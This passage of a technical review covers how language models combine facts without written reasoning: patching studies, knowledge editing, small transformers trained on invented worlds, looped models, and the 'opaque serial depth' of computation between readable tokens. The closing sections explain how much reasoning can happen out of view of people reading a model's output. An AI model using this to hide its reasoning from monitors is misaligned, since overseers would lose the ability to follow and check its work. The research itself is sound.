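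Khandelwal and Pavlick also found a pattern in which tasks lacked a visible middle step. Let e(x) be the vector with which the model represents the input, such as a film title, and u(y) the unembedding vector of the answer. They looked for one fixed vector t for each task such that

u(y) ≈ e(x) + t

The better this fitted, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result tended to be, with a strong correlation across tasks (r² = 0.65). One suggested explanation is that models treat such a task as a single relation, much as a person might know "film to year" as one association. However, the fit may partly reflect how similar the answers are to one another. Year tokens have much in common, so one vector t could bring almost any film close to almost any year.

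The lens could also have missed the director, as it missed "plasma" in most of GPT-2's layers. When Khandelwal and Pavlick used a different readout, the correlation with the fit fell to an r² of 0.30. The experiment is good evidence that models handle formally similar tasks in different ways, but it is weaker evidence that any particular answer skipped the middle step.

### Editing one fact and asking again

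Editing the bridge fact in the model's weights can also expose a shortcut. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and also associates the Games directly with Asia. A researcher edits the first fact so that the model names France as the host. When asked which continent will host the next Games, the model should now answer Europe if it works through the country, but will still answer Asia if it uses the direct association.

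Ju and colleagues ran this test with three editing methods on two older models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2, using 3,000 chains of two to four facts. In more than two thirds of the chains, the first and last entities appeared together on Wikipedia. After the edits, they asked about each chain in three wordings. For 15 to 24 per cent of the chains, depending on the model and method, the model answered every single-fact question correctly but gave the old answer to at least one wording of the combined question. The chains where this happened most often tended to have entities that appear together more frequently, as we would expect if the model had learned a direct association.

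But an old answer can survive for another reason. An edit may change how the model answers a direct question about the host country without changing the representation it forms in the middle of a longer question. The model would then still go through a country, but it would be the one it gave before the edit. Ju and colleagues also tried switching off the neurons that contributed most to the combined answers. With one editing method, this reduced the old answers from 31 to 21 per cent in LLaMA-2 but hardly at all in GPT-J. Even the larger reduction doesn't show whether the model took a shortcut or went through a country, because those neurons might support the old answer in either case. A shortcut to the old answer also can't explain most of the models' errors, which were new wrong answers.

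### Natural, filtered and invented facts

The main risk of testing with unfiltered natural facts is spurious success, where the model answers correctly without combining the facts. An advantage is that these tests use knowledge the model picked up in ordinary training, from many texts and in many wordings.

Filtering removes many shortcuts but also changes what the test measures. In Ju and colleagues' data, a filter on co-occurrence would remove the question about where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters, since "Fanta" and "Atlanta" often appear together. It would keep a question about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country. Models may recall such obscure facts less reliably in the middle of a longer question than when asked directly, so they may fail even when they can combine the facts. The choice of facts affects accuracy even among questions built to the same design. With filler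 tokens, restricting the January 2026 set to better-known facts raised Opus 4's two-hop accuracy from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53. Filters also miss some shortcuts, because developers rarely publish their training text and researchers have to search substitutes such as Wikipedia.

Invented facts rule out remembered answers, provided that the model never sees the first and last entities together. If the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall anything, and Detkov and colleagues' results show that this is much easier. Researchers can instead train the facts into the weights, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans did in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). But a model may store a fact from brief extra training differently from one it saw throughout its original training, so if it fails to combine two invented facts, the cause may be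 how it learned them.

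## Why newly trained facts often fail to combine

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model (trains a finished model a little further) on two invented facts in separate documents: Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model can then state either fact, and it can work out in writing where Russ's spouse was born. But if it has to name the city immediately, without writing out the steps, it does no better than guessing. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reported this failure. The name echoes the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

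They made up 693 such chains, each with a person, a spouse and a city. The training text stated each fact in 30 paraphrases and kept the two facts of a chain apart. For 450 chains, it also contained the combined question with both a direct answer and a written-out one, so the models saw many examples of the task. For the other 243 chains, which were used for testing, the models had learned both facts but had never seen the combined question.

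The four models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, did well on the held-out chains with written reasoning and scored at chance without it. Accuracy could miss a partial success, because a model might make the right city a little more likely without ranking it first. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, −log p(right answer), and found that it was no lower than the loss on answers shuffled between questions.

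They then tried two fixes. In one, they trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the model could look up Hay's birthplace after it had formed "Hay". Direct answers did not improve.

The other repair added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its hidden states. One version trained the hidden state so that the logit lens would show the entity's name, and the other trained it to resemble the name's input embedding, the vector that enters the bottom layer when the model reads the name. The models met these targets on the training questions but hardly at all on new ones. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether forming "Hay" would have helped, because the models still didn't form it on the test questions.

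### When the facts do combine

Llama 3 8B can sometimes combine facts in the same kind of chain under easier conditions. It answered some combined questions directly when the prompt stated both facts among ten other chains, and when both facts had appeared in the same fine-tuning document.

The second result is weak evidence of composition, because the model can associate Russ with Showing if the same document mentions both. When Balesni and colleagues added the facts from ten other chains to the document, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance. Even this small advantage could come from learning which cities appeared in the same document as Russ.

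Combining invented facts with real ones gives better evidence, because the model can't have memorized the answers. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked questions that also required a fact it already knew, such as who created her favorite language. Over 17 sets of about 20 facts each, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, but it directly answered roughly 20 per cent of the combined questions.

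That result doesn't fit the claim in the subtitle of *The Two-Hop Curse* that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. Balesni and colleagues retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and now warn that failures as well as successes can be spurious.

They also suggested a cause, though it was speculation at that point. A model learns "Hay" as a word to output when it learns whom Russ married, but as a word in the input when it learns where Hay was born. The representation it learns for outputting the name may not work when the name is in the input.

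### A word to say and an entity to read

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested a version of this idea on facts edited into a trained model. One edit makes the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. Asked for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answers "Latvia", repeating the word it was trained to say. After another edit moves the origin of gelato to Portugal, the model still uses the old country and gives the capital of gelato's home country as Rome.

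Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's output but not the hidden state that the second lookup uses. The model can find the official language only if its hidden state at the end of "the country where she holds citizenship" resembles its hidden state just after reading "Latvia".

Shi first used patching to find where unedited models need a representation of the entity described in a two-hop question. Shi took the hidden state at the entity's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about Latvia") and inserted it at the end of the description in the question. In early to middle layers, this raised accuracy from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent across three models, compared with 22–34 per cent when the prompt named the entity. Patching in late layers had little effect. When Shi blocked later positions from accessing the description only from layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers onwards,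 the model kept nearly all its correct answers, so it has finished using the description by then. Shi calls the layers in between the "reading window".

Fine-tuning barely changed the hidden states in that window. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the state at the end of the description was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before the edit and only 38 per cent after it.

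The most direct evidence comes from replacing only that state in fine-tuned models. On Qwen2.5, inserting the model's own representation of the new entity roughly doubled accuracy, to about 54 per cent. Inserting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The second fact was therefore already available for many of the questions the model got wrong.

### Training the model to read the new fact

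If this is right, training the bridge representation directly should help. Let d(s) be a description such as "the country of citizenship of s", and h_t(d(s)) the hidden state at its last token, at layer t of the model in training. Let e_t(o) be the original model's hidden state at the name of the new entity o in "This is about o". Shi adds a term that shrinks the distance between them:

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

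L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on sentences that state the new fact, and w is 3. L_keep measures a similar distance for three other people or things with the same relation, to keep the edit from changing their descriptions too. The reading window ends at layer t. Training doesn't need any two-hop questions.

Shi tested this on 213 questions from MQuAKE, a standard benchmark for knowledge editing. To answer each question, the model must go from a newly trained fact to a second fact that it had already learned. The answer is never the word that the edit trains the model to produce. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B each scored 30 per cent after plain fine-tuning, and 71, 62 and 63 per cent respectively with the added term. Before editing, they scored 54, 51 and 52 per cent on the corresponding questions about the original facts.

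The comparison with the unedited models is imperfect because the edit changes the second hop from Russia to Latvia, and one may be easier than the other. Each edit also had its own set of added weights and 40 passes over its training text. The gain over plain fine-tuning is stronger evidence. It held when Shi counted only answers that came first and didn't also name the bridge or the old answer (50 against 15 per cent on Qwen2.5).

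The result also depended on the target. Pulling the same hidden state equally hard towards the direction that makes the model say the new entity gave only 22 or 23 per cent. This may be why Balesni and colleagues' logit-lens signal would not have helped much even if the models had learned it properly.

The method also makes the models lose some of what they knew about other subjects of the same relation. Qwen2.5 kept 66 per cent of the facts it had right before, and Llama-3 only 46 per cent. With plain fine-tuning, they kept even fewer, at 42 and 26 per cent.

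Some ordinary failures to combine known facts may have the same cause. Shi took facts that Qwen2.5 already knew and rewrote them with the added term. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose second hop was not in the training text then rose from 75 to 89 per cent, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 per cent.

### Half-invented chains again

Shi's account has to accommodate the chains about Scala, where plain fine-tuning was enough for some correct answers. Shi reran that test with 18 sets of facts, and the scores show how much the interpretation depends on the comparison:

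| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With Shi's added term | 49% | 41% |
| Question names the real entity | 67% | 66% |

Balesni and colleagues compared their 20 per cent with the near-zero score on wholly invented chains and concluded that models can compose. Shi compares 17 per cent with 67 per cent and calls the same behaviour the curse. Both descriptions are fair, since fine-tuning sometimes puts the bridge into a usable form but usually doesn't. The original success also looks less impressive beside the scores before training, because Llama already got 8 per cent right by guessing and fine-tuning hardly raised Qwen's score.

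### Practice questions as a remedy

Other researchers attribute the failure to a lack of practice in using the new fact. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the layers that common editing methods change. An edit confined to early layers fails if the new fact is the second hop, because the model may not identify that fact's subject until after those layers have run. An edit confined to late layers fails if the new fact is the first hop.

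CaKE therefore trains all layers on small exercises that use the new fact. For the fact that a person has become a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people wearing different colours and asks for the citizenship of the one in green. Another says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks on which page the person's country appears. On one version of MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B answered 57 per cent of questions with several hops correctly after this training, compared with 28 per cent after fine-tuning on the plain facts.

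On Shi's 213 questions, however, CaKE scored 27, 34 and 31 per cent, about the same as plain fine-tuning. The questions probably explain the difference. In 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the answer was the newly trained word. A model that has only become more likely to output "Japan" will get many of those right, and models trained with plain fine-tuning already answered 81 to 89 per cent of them correctly.

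In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation, training a model on its own better-informed answers. They put each new fact in a short story and have the model write questions that require the fact as a middle step. A copy of the model answers the questions with the story provided, and the model being trained learns to match those answers, usually without the story.

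Shi's version of self-distillation scored 34 to 38 per cent on the 213 questions, a little better than plain fine-tuning. This only partly tests Gao and colleagues' method, because Shi gave the better-informed copy only the new fact and used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters instead of 32 or 70 billion.

### Two new facts at once

Shi's bridge entities were always real, such as Latvia, whose language the model had already learned. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the case of Russ, Hay and Showing, where both facts are new. Making "Russ's spouse" look like "Hay" inside the model could repair the first hop. But the model learned the second fact only from sentences with the word "Hay" in the input, so it may not be able to retrieve the birthplace from a "Hay" that it formed internally.

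Two papers give reasons to expect this second problem. In small models trained from scratch, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that a second fact seen only on its own never became usable this way, even though the bridge formed correctly. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much models can store, and its results suggest that a transformer must learn each fact twice to combine facts without written reasoning. Ordinary training may already have supplied the second copy of a fact about Scala, but brief fine-tuning on isolated facts about Hay probably would not. This would reconcile Shi's results with the complete failure on wholly invented chains, though Shi's method has not been tested on them.

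Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, also trained models on both facts of each chain, but used facts about real entities, such as genes and the drugs that target them. Before training, the models correctly answered at most 6 per cent of the questions about single facts. After learning 1,000 facts almost perfectly, they correctly answered between 5 and 18 per cent of the two-hop questions.

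When a model was trained only on the facts behind one question, accuracy was between 30 and 61 per cent. This large improvement may come from guessing, because the model was trained to give just two answers. If the question asks for a drug and only one of them is a drug, the model can choose it without combining the facts.

Dai and colleagues argue that the new information is present but in the wrong layers. They copied the hidden state of a chain's first entity from one layer to another within the same question, and at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 54 per cent of the biomedical questions. These figures are an upper limit, because a 36-layer model allows 1,296 attempts at each question. The control, which inserted the state of an unrelated entity, allowed only one attempt per layer.

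They also used the idea to add a term to the training loss that pulls the first entity's middle-layer state towards its later state. Two-hop accuracy roughly doubled on two Qwen models, but only to 17 and 19 per cent, and it rose by about two points on two Llama models. On Shi's 213 questions, fine-tuning with this term did worse than plain fine-tuning.

The best result with several new facts comes from Gao and colleagues. They replaced real officials and company heads with invented people and asked Qwen3-32B questions that needed two or three of the new facts. When the model answered without written reasoning, their method scored 72 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning scored 37 per cent. Self-distillation on single-fact questions alone reached 63 per cent, so the multi-hop practice explains only part of the gain. The stories may also have mentioned some of the facts together, which Balesni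 and colleagues had avoided with Russ and Hay.

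## Small models trained on invented facts

A model fine-tuned on invented facts has already learned from an enormous amount of other text. To control everything a model learns, some researchers instead train small transformers from scratch on a made-up world, choosing every fact and question the model sees.

Imagine a world with three people, Ann, Ben and Cleo, and two relations, "teacher" and "boss". Ben is both Ann's teacher and her boss, and Cleo is Ben's boss. Each name and each relation is one token, and the model has to predict the token after the arrow:

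Ann teacher → Ben

Ann boss → Ben

Ben boss → Cleo

Ann teacher boss → Cleo

The first three lines are single facts. The last is a two-hop question about the boss of Ann's teacher, with Ben as the bridge entity.

### Composing long after memorising

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built such a world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. They trained an eight-layer model on all the facts and on two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of them (the practised facts). The model saw the other 5 per cent (the isolated facts) only on their own.

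In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the training data had 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact. The model memorised this data in about 14,000 updates, but up to that point it had answered at most 9 per cent of new questions about practised facts correctly. With further training, accuracy on the new questions approached 100 per cent after roughly 50 times as many updates, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts was still zero after 2 million updates.

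Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to find out what had changed. In the finished model, the lower layers look up Ann's teacher, and at layer 5 the hidden state over "teacher" represents Ben. The upper layers combine this with the relation "boss" to produce Cleo. The logit lens already showed Ben when the model had just memorised its training data, but the hidden state had little influence on the answer then. The model had probably memorised "Ann teacher boss → Cleo" as a whole, and only later learned to use Ben.

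The suggested reason for the switch is that composing requires the model to store less. Let N be the number of practised facts and φ the number of two-hop training questions per practised fact. The number of items to store is then

memorising: N + φN

composing: at most 2N

A model that composes facts needs one copy of each in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second. That is at most 2N items, instead of 8.2N when φ = 7.2. Weight decay, a routine part of training that keeps shrinking a model's weights, favours the solution that stores fewer items. If this is right, raising either φ or the weight decay should make grokking faster, and both did. Adding entities without changing φ did not speed it up.

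But a high φ also makes the test easier. Each practised fact can combine with about 19 others, so at φ = 7.2 the model trains on more than a third of all possible questions about these facts. At φ = 18, the model reached 97 per cent accuracy before it had finished learning its training data, but that data included about 95 per cent of the possible questions.

The need for two copies explains the failure on isolated facts. Suppose "Ben boss → Cleo" is isolated. The model stores it in the lower layers, which is enough for questions about that fact alone, and no training question requires a second copy higher up. By the time the model works out at layer 5 that Ann's teacher is Ben, it has already passed the layers that store Ben's boss.

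Comparisons don't have this problem. To tell whether Ann is older than Ben, a model that has learned their ages can look up both at the same time in the lower layers and compare them higher up. Wang and colleagues found that models learned to do this for isolated facts too, again only after grokking. In a harder version of the task, the training data omitted some people's ages and included only comparisons between them and people whose ages were given. The model still compared two people with missing ages correctly 99 per cent of the time, and it had worked out most of those ages.

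### Why the second fact matters more

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested questions that combine a practised fact with an isolated one. They label practised facts I (in-distribution) and isolated facts O (out-of-distribution). The isolated fact comes first in an OI question and second in an IO question.

The abilities appeared in a fixed order. The model memorised its training data, then learned to answer new II questions, and much later OI questions. It never learned to answer IO or OO questions. To check that the second fact was responsible, Ye and colleagues removed every training question in which certain facts came second. The model then failed on new questions with those facts in second place, but answered correctly when they came first.

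They also found that the logit lens revealed the bridge entity in 92 per cent of cases while the model was still memorising and couldn't yet compose, so finding the entity this way doesn't show that a model can compose. When the model began to generalise, its hidden states for the same bridge entity, reached through different facts, became more alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, with an eight-layer model that showed the same pattern on the four kinds of question. To use our example, they took the hidden state for Ben at layer 5 from "Ann boss" and inserted it into "Ann teacher boss" at the same layer. If the model represents Ben the same way in both, it should still answer Cleo. Early in training, these swaps usually failed. Swaps between practised facts began to work as the model learned II questions, and swaps that used isolated facts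 began to work later, as it improved on OI questions.

The first hop therefore works even for isolated facts, so the problem must be in the second. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single facts teaches the upper layers the wrong skill. Given "Ben boss", the model has already retrieved Cleo by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn a representation of Cleo into the output "Cleo". In a two-hop question, they receive a representation of Ben and have to look up his boss.

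To test this, the researchers used a single matrix to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers do little more than translate when the question is a single fact. In a second experiment, which gives more direct evidence about the failure, they trained only the upper layers a little further on isolated facts, supplied as hidden states for "Ben" and "boss" instead of as tokens. The model improved substantially on IO and OO questions, although this extra training included no two-hop questions.

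### Running the same layers twice

Since the lower layers can already look up Ben's boss, another solution is to use them again. A looped transformer runs the same layers, f, more than once:

h₁ = f(h₀)

h₂ = f(h₁)

The first run can find Ben and the second can find his boss, using the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their model let it compose isolated facts, though it learned this slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested the same design on all four kinds of question, both in their artificial world and on sentences made from Wikidata facts:

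| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped, artificial world | Looped, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | partial success | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near chance | 84% | 66% |

A looped model with a more modern, Llama-style design did worse in the artificial world when both facts were isolated, at 54 per cent.

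Looping also changed how the model represents Ben. In the ordinary model, the hidden state for Ben at layer 5 during a two-hop question had almost no similarity to the state just after the model reads the name "Ben" (a cosine similarity of about 0, where 1 means the same direction). In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Shi's added training term, which helped much larger models combine edited facts, was meant to encourage the same kind of match.

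Extra layers alone don't have this effect. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer block that runs twice with an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation. Only the looped model learned to combine isolated facts. It needed about 7,000 passes through the training data, while a four-loop version needed about 2,000.

But looping doesn't guarantee that the second run can use the first run's result. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divided their world into two groups of 500 entities and gave the model practice questions about only one group. Their looped model correctly answered 71 per cent of new questions about that group, but only 8 per cent about the other. After the first run, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1, yet the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only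 about 0.3 with the embedding of that entity's name.

Fu and colleagues then mixed some of the embedding into the hidden state between the two runs, without retraining the model:

h_new = (1 − α)h + α · embedding of the top word in the logit lens

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the unpractised group rose to 26 per cent, and with α around 0.5 it was close to 100 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model had the facts it needed but couldn't use the bridge in the form it had produced. Accuracy may also have started so low because the model had only two questions per practised fact, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' experiment.

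### Teaching the model that Ben is Ben

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried a much simpler remedy. For every bridge entity, they added a line such as "Ben → Ben", which they call an identity bridge, to the training data. The rest of the data was single facts, with no two-hop questions. In the simplest world, this was enough for several transformer designs to answer nearly all two-hop questions correctly.

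However, the models may have learned a shortcut. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each input token adds a fixed score to every possible answer. The score for Cleo is then

score(Cleo) = W[Ann, Cleo] + W[teacher, Cleo] + W[boss, Cleo]

where W[Ann, Cleo] is how strongly the token "Ann" favours the answer Cleo. The extra line and the fact about Ben's boss make "Ben" favour both Ben and Cleo. Training tends to reuse such patterns, so "Ann", which has to favour Ben, comes to favour Cleo as well. The token "boss" then raises the scores of people who can be final answers. The model outputs "Cleo" because it associates her with Ann, without looking up Ben's boss.

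This shortcut should work less well if Ann's teacher and boss are different people with different bosses, because "Ann" would then make both answers more likely. Accuracy did fall as the number of possible answers per person rose from one to nine, in both full transformers and the simplified model. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. They also made the hidden state after "Ann teacher" more similar to the one for "Ben", as we would expect if the model had started to compose the two facts.

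*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can't learn two-hop reasoning without identity bridges, because its representations of Ben as an answer and as an input remain nearly unrelated. The proof doesn't cover every kind of training data. Wang and colleagues' model learned to compose practised facts without identity bridges, so practice questions can evidently link the two representations too.

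### More hops need more data and more layers

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many training examples a model needs as reasoning chains get longer. In an invented world with 500 people and 20 relations, a 12-layer model learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples. It needed 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. With 1 million, it answered only 6 per cent of four-hop questions correctly.

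The main cause seems to be the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 20ᵏ for k hops, or 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed one relation for the first hop and one for the second, 20,000 examples were enough for four-hop questions. The amount of training data needed also grows more slowly than the number of possible questions. The model trained on half of all two-hop questions, but needed only a quarter of the three-hop questions and an eighth of the four-hop ones.

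Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones reduced the number of four-hop examples it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less.

Longer chains also need more layers. In a smaller world, with enough training data for a 12-layer model to succeed, accuracy depended on depth as follows:

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
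|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Activation patching suggests why. In a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, and later ones mattered in progressively higher layers. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers L, assuming that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question:

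L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used to store each number, d is the length of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. For a model with 16-bit numbers, hidden states of length 768 and 12 heads, the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. For chains of practical length, the table is therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

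Loops can take the place of some of these layers. Kohli and colleagues trained looped models on chains of up to 12 hops, and the best of them could solve chains of up to 19 hops when run with more loops at test time. But with too many loops, the models became less confident in the right answer, a problem known as overthinking.

### How much carries over to large models

The difference between practised and isolated facts fits the fine-tuning results quite well. Balesni and colleagues' questions about Nadia and Scala resemble OI questions because only the first fact was new, and the model answered some of them correctly. Their questions about Russ and Hay resemble OO questions because both facts were new, and the models did no better than guessing.

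After ordinary fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues' model answered over a third of the questions in which every fact was new, although the small-model results would lead us to expect a score near zero. Stories that mentioned some of the facts together may have helped.

Large models also start with advantages that the small ones lack. They can already repeat a name on request, which Lin and colleagues regard as a kind of identity bridge, and they have seen well-known people and places in many roles. But ordinary text is unlikely to contain seven combined statements for every obscure fact, so models may learn to compose popular facts in this way and still treat obscure ones as isolated. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance about large models, whose knowledge is far richer and may interact in other ways.

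Lin and colleagues also looked for their shortcut in large models. After fine-tuning on single facts, the models correctly answered some new two-hop questions, such as where a novel's author was born. For these questions, an incomplete prompt like "the novel was born in the city of" also made the right city more likely. Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a direct association between novel and city. But the model might have processed the odd prompt as if it were about the author, and so still gone through the bridge entity.

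There is better evidence that small models can predict which architectures work well. Tests on artificial tasks with models of under 100 million parameters had suggested that transformers benefit from Canon layers, which mix in information from the preceding few tokens. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and found that Canon layers also helped the larger models.

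On two-hop questions, the larger models did too poorly for a useful comparison. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and then introduced three others, each born in the same year as one of the first three. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time. The best models scored about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

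These models were trained only on ordinary text prediction. The best finished models in the *ImplicitHop* tests had no such trouble with facts stated in the prompt, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of transformers. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in a model's main training, because the skill can be hard to teach later.

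## How many steps fit into one answer without written working

The small models needed extra layers for longer chains of facts. A trained model has a fixed number of layers for all its unwritten steps, so the layers it uses on early steps are not available for later ones. Suppose a model with 80 layers works out at layer 27 that John Lennon performed the song "Imagine". It then has 53 layers left to look up his spouse.

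### Where the two lookups happen

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, gave six Llama and Pythia models questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and looked for both lookups (of the performer and of the spouse). They left out questions that a model could answer from a fragment like "The spouse of Imagine is", since a correct answer to the fragment suggests a shortcut.

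To read a hidden state, the researchers copied it into another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in a placeholder that the state replaces. If the state from a given layer over the word "Imagine" makes the model continue with "John Lennon", the model has probably identified the performer by that layer. Unlike the logit lens, this method can recover names that take several tokens.

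When the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity at the end of the description in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, and the answer at the last word of the prompt in 71 to 86 per cent. In LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 27 on average and the answer at layer 31. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the averages were about layer 8 and layer 17.

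Models may often fail at two-step questions because the first lookup finishes too late. If so, the bridge entity, which is the result of that lookup, should appear in later layers when a model knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong than when it answers correctly. It did in four of the six models tested, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B, but it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

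Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a second experiment, called back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the state at the same word in an earlier layer. This lets the model use its early layers again, as a looped transformer does by design. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the model's wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

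As in Dai and colleagues' experiment, those figures are upper limits, because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A rescue also doesn't always show that the second fact was stored in too low a layer. When Biran and colleagues patched the state over "Imagine", the best source layers were the low ones. The first lookup takes place there, so the patch may often have helped the model finish that lookup.

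### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Some tasks need more depth as the input gets longer. For example, a prompt might say that five people each hold a book, then list swaps between them. Following the swaps one at a time takes one step per swap. A faster method merges pairs of neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merges pairs of neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and 2,000 take 11. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit as the list gets longer.

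William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no such circuit can track the books through lists of every length, so the number of layers has to grow with the length of the list. They later showed that growth in proportion to the logarithm of the length is enough.

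Writing intermediate steps also removes the limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from the number of tokens it writes before answering, where n is the length of the input:

| Tokens written | What the transformer gains |
|---|---|
| About log n | Very little |
| About n | It can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the books |
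| Any polynomial in n | It can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't rule out an 80-layer model handling 1,000 swaps, since merging would take 10 rounds, leaving 8 layers for each round. They also don't show that a model would learn the merging method in training.

### Measuring the depth between readable steps

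Layers are a crude unit of depth, because one layer can contain a longer calculation than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the whole computation into basic operations on at most two numbers each. Adding eight numbers then has a depth of three, because the additions can happen in pairs. The depth of a function f is

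depth(f) = the smallest possible value, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

The definition allows only circuits of reasonable size, because an enormous lookup table could make almost any computation shallow. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth between one point that people can read and the next. For an ordinary transformer, those points are its tokens, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

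Finding the shallowest circuit is hardly ever feasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits of 4,490 operations for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 27B version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

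Here L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state and S the number of tokens in the text, with both logarithms rounded up. For a model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, a text of 1,000 tokens gives a depth of 6,320. Doubling the text to 2,000 tokens raises the depth only to 6,400, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

Open models have deepened slowly. Among those that use chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth would increase quickly if models fed hidden states, instead of tokens, back into the bottom layer, because each pass would then add its depth to that of the passes before it.

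The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand the intermediate versions, and 28.6 times if they cannot. Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary tokens as readable even if later training garbles the written reasoning, which lets them calculate the depth before training starts. A low depth therefore limits how much a model can compute between tokens, but people may still be unable to follow what the model writes.

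### Whether models use the depth they have

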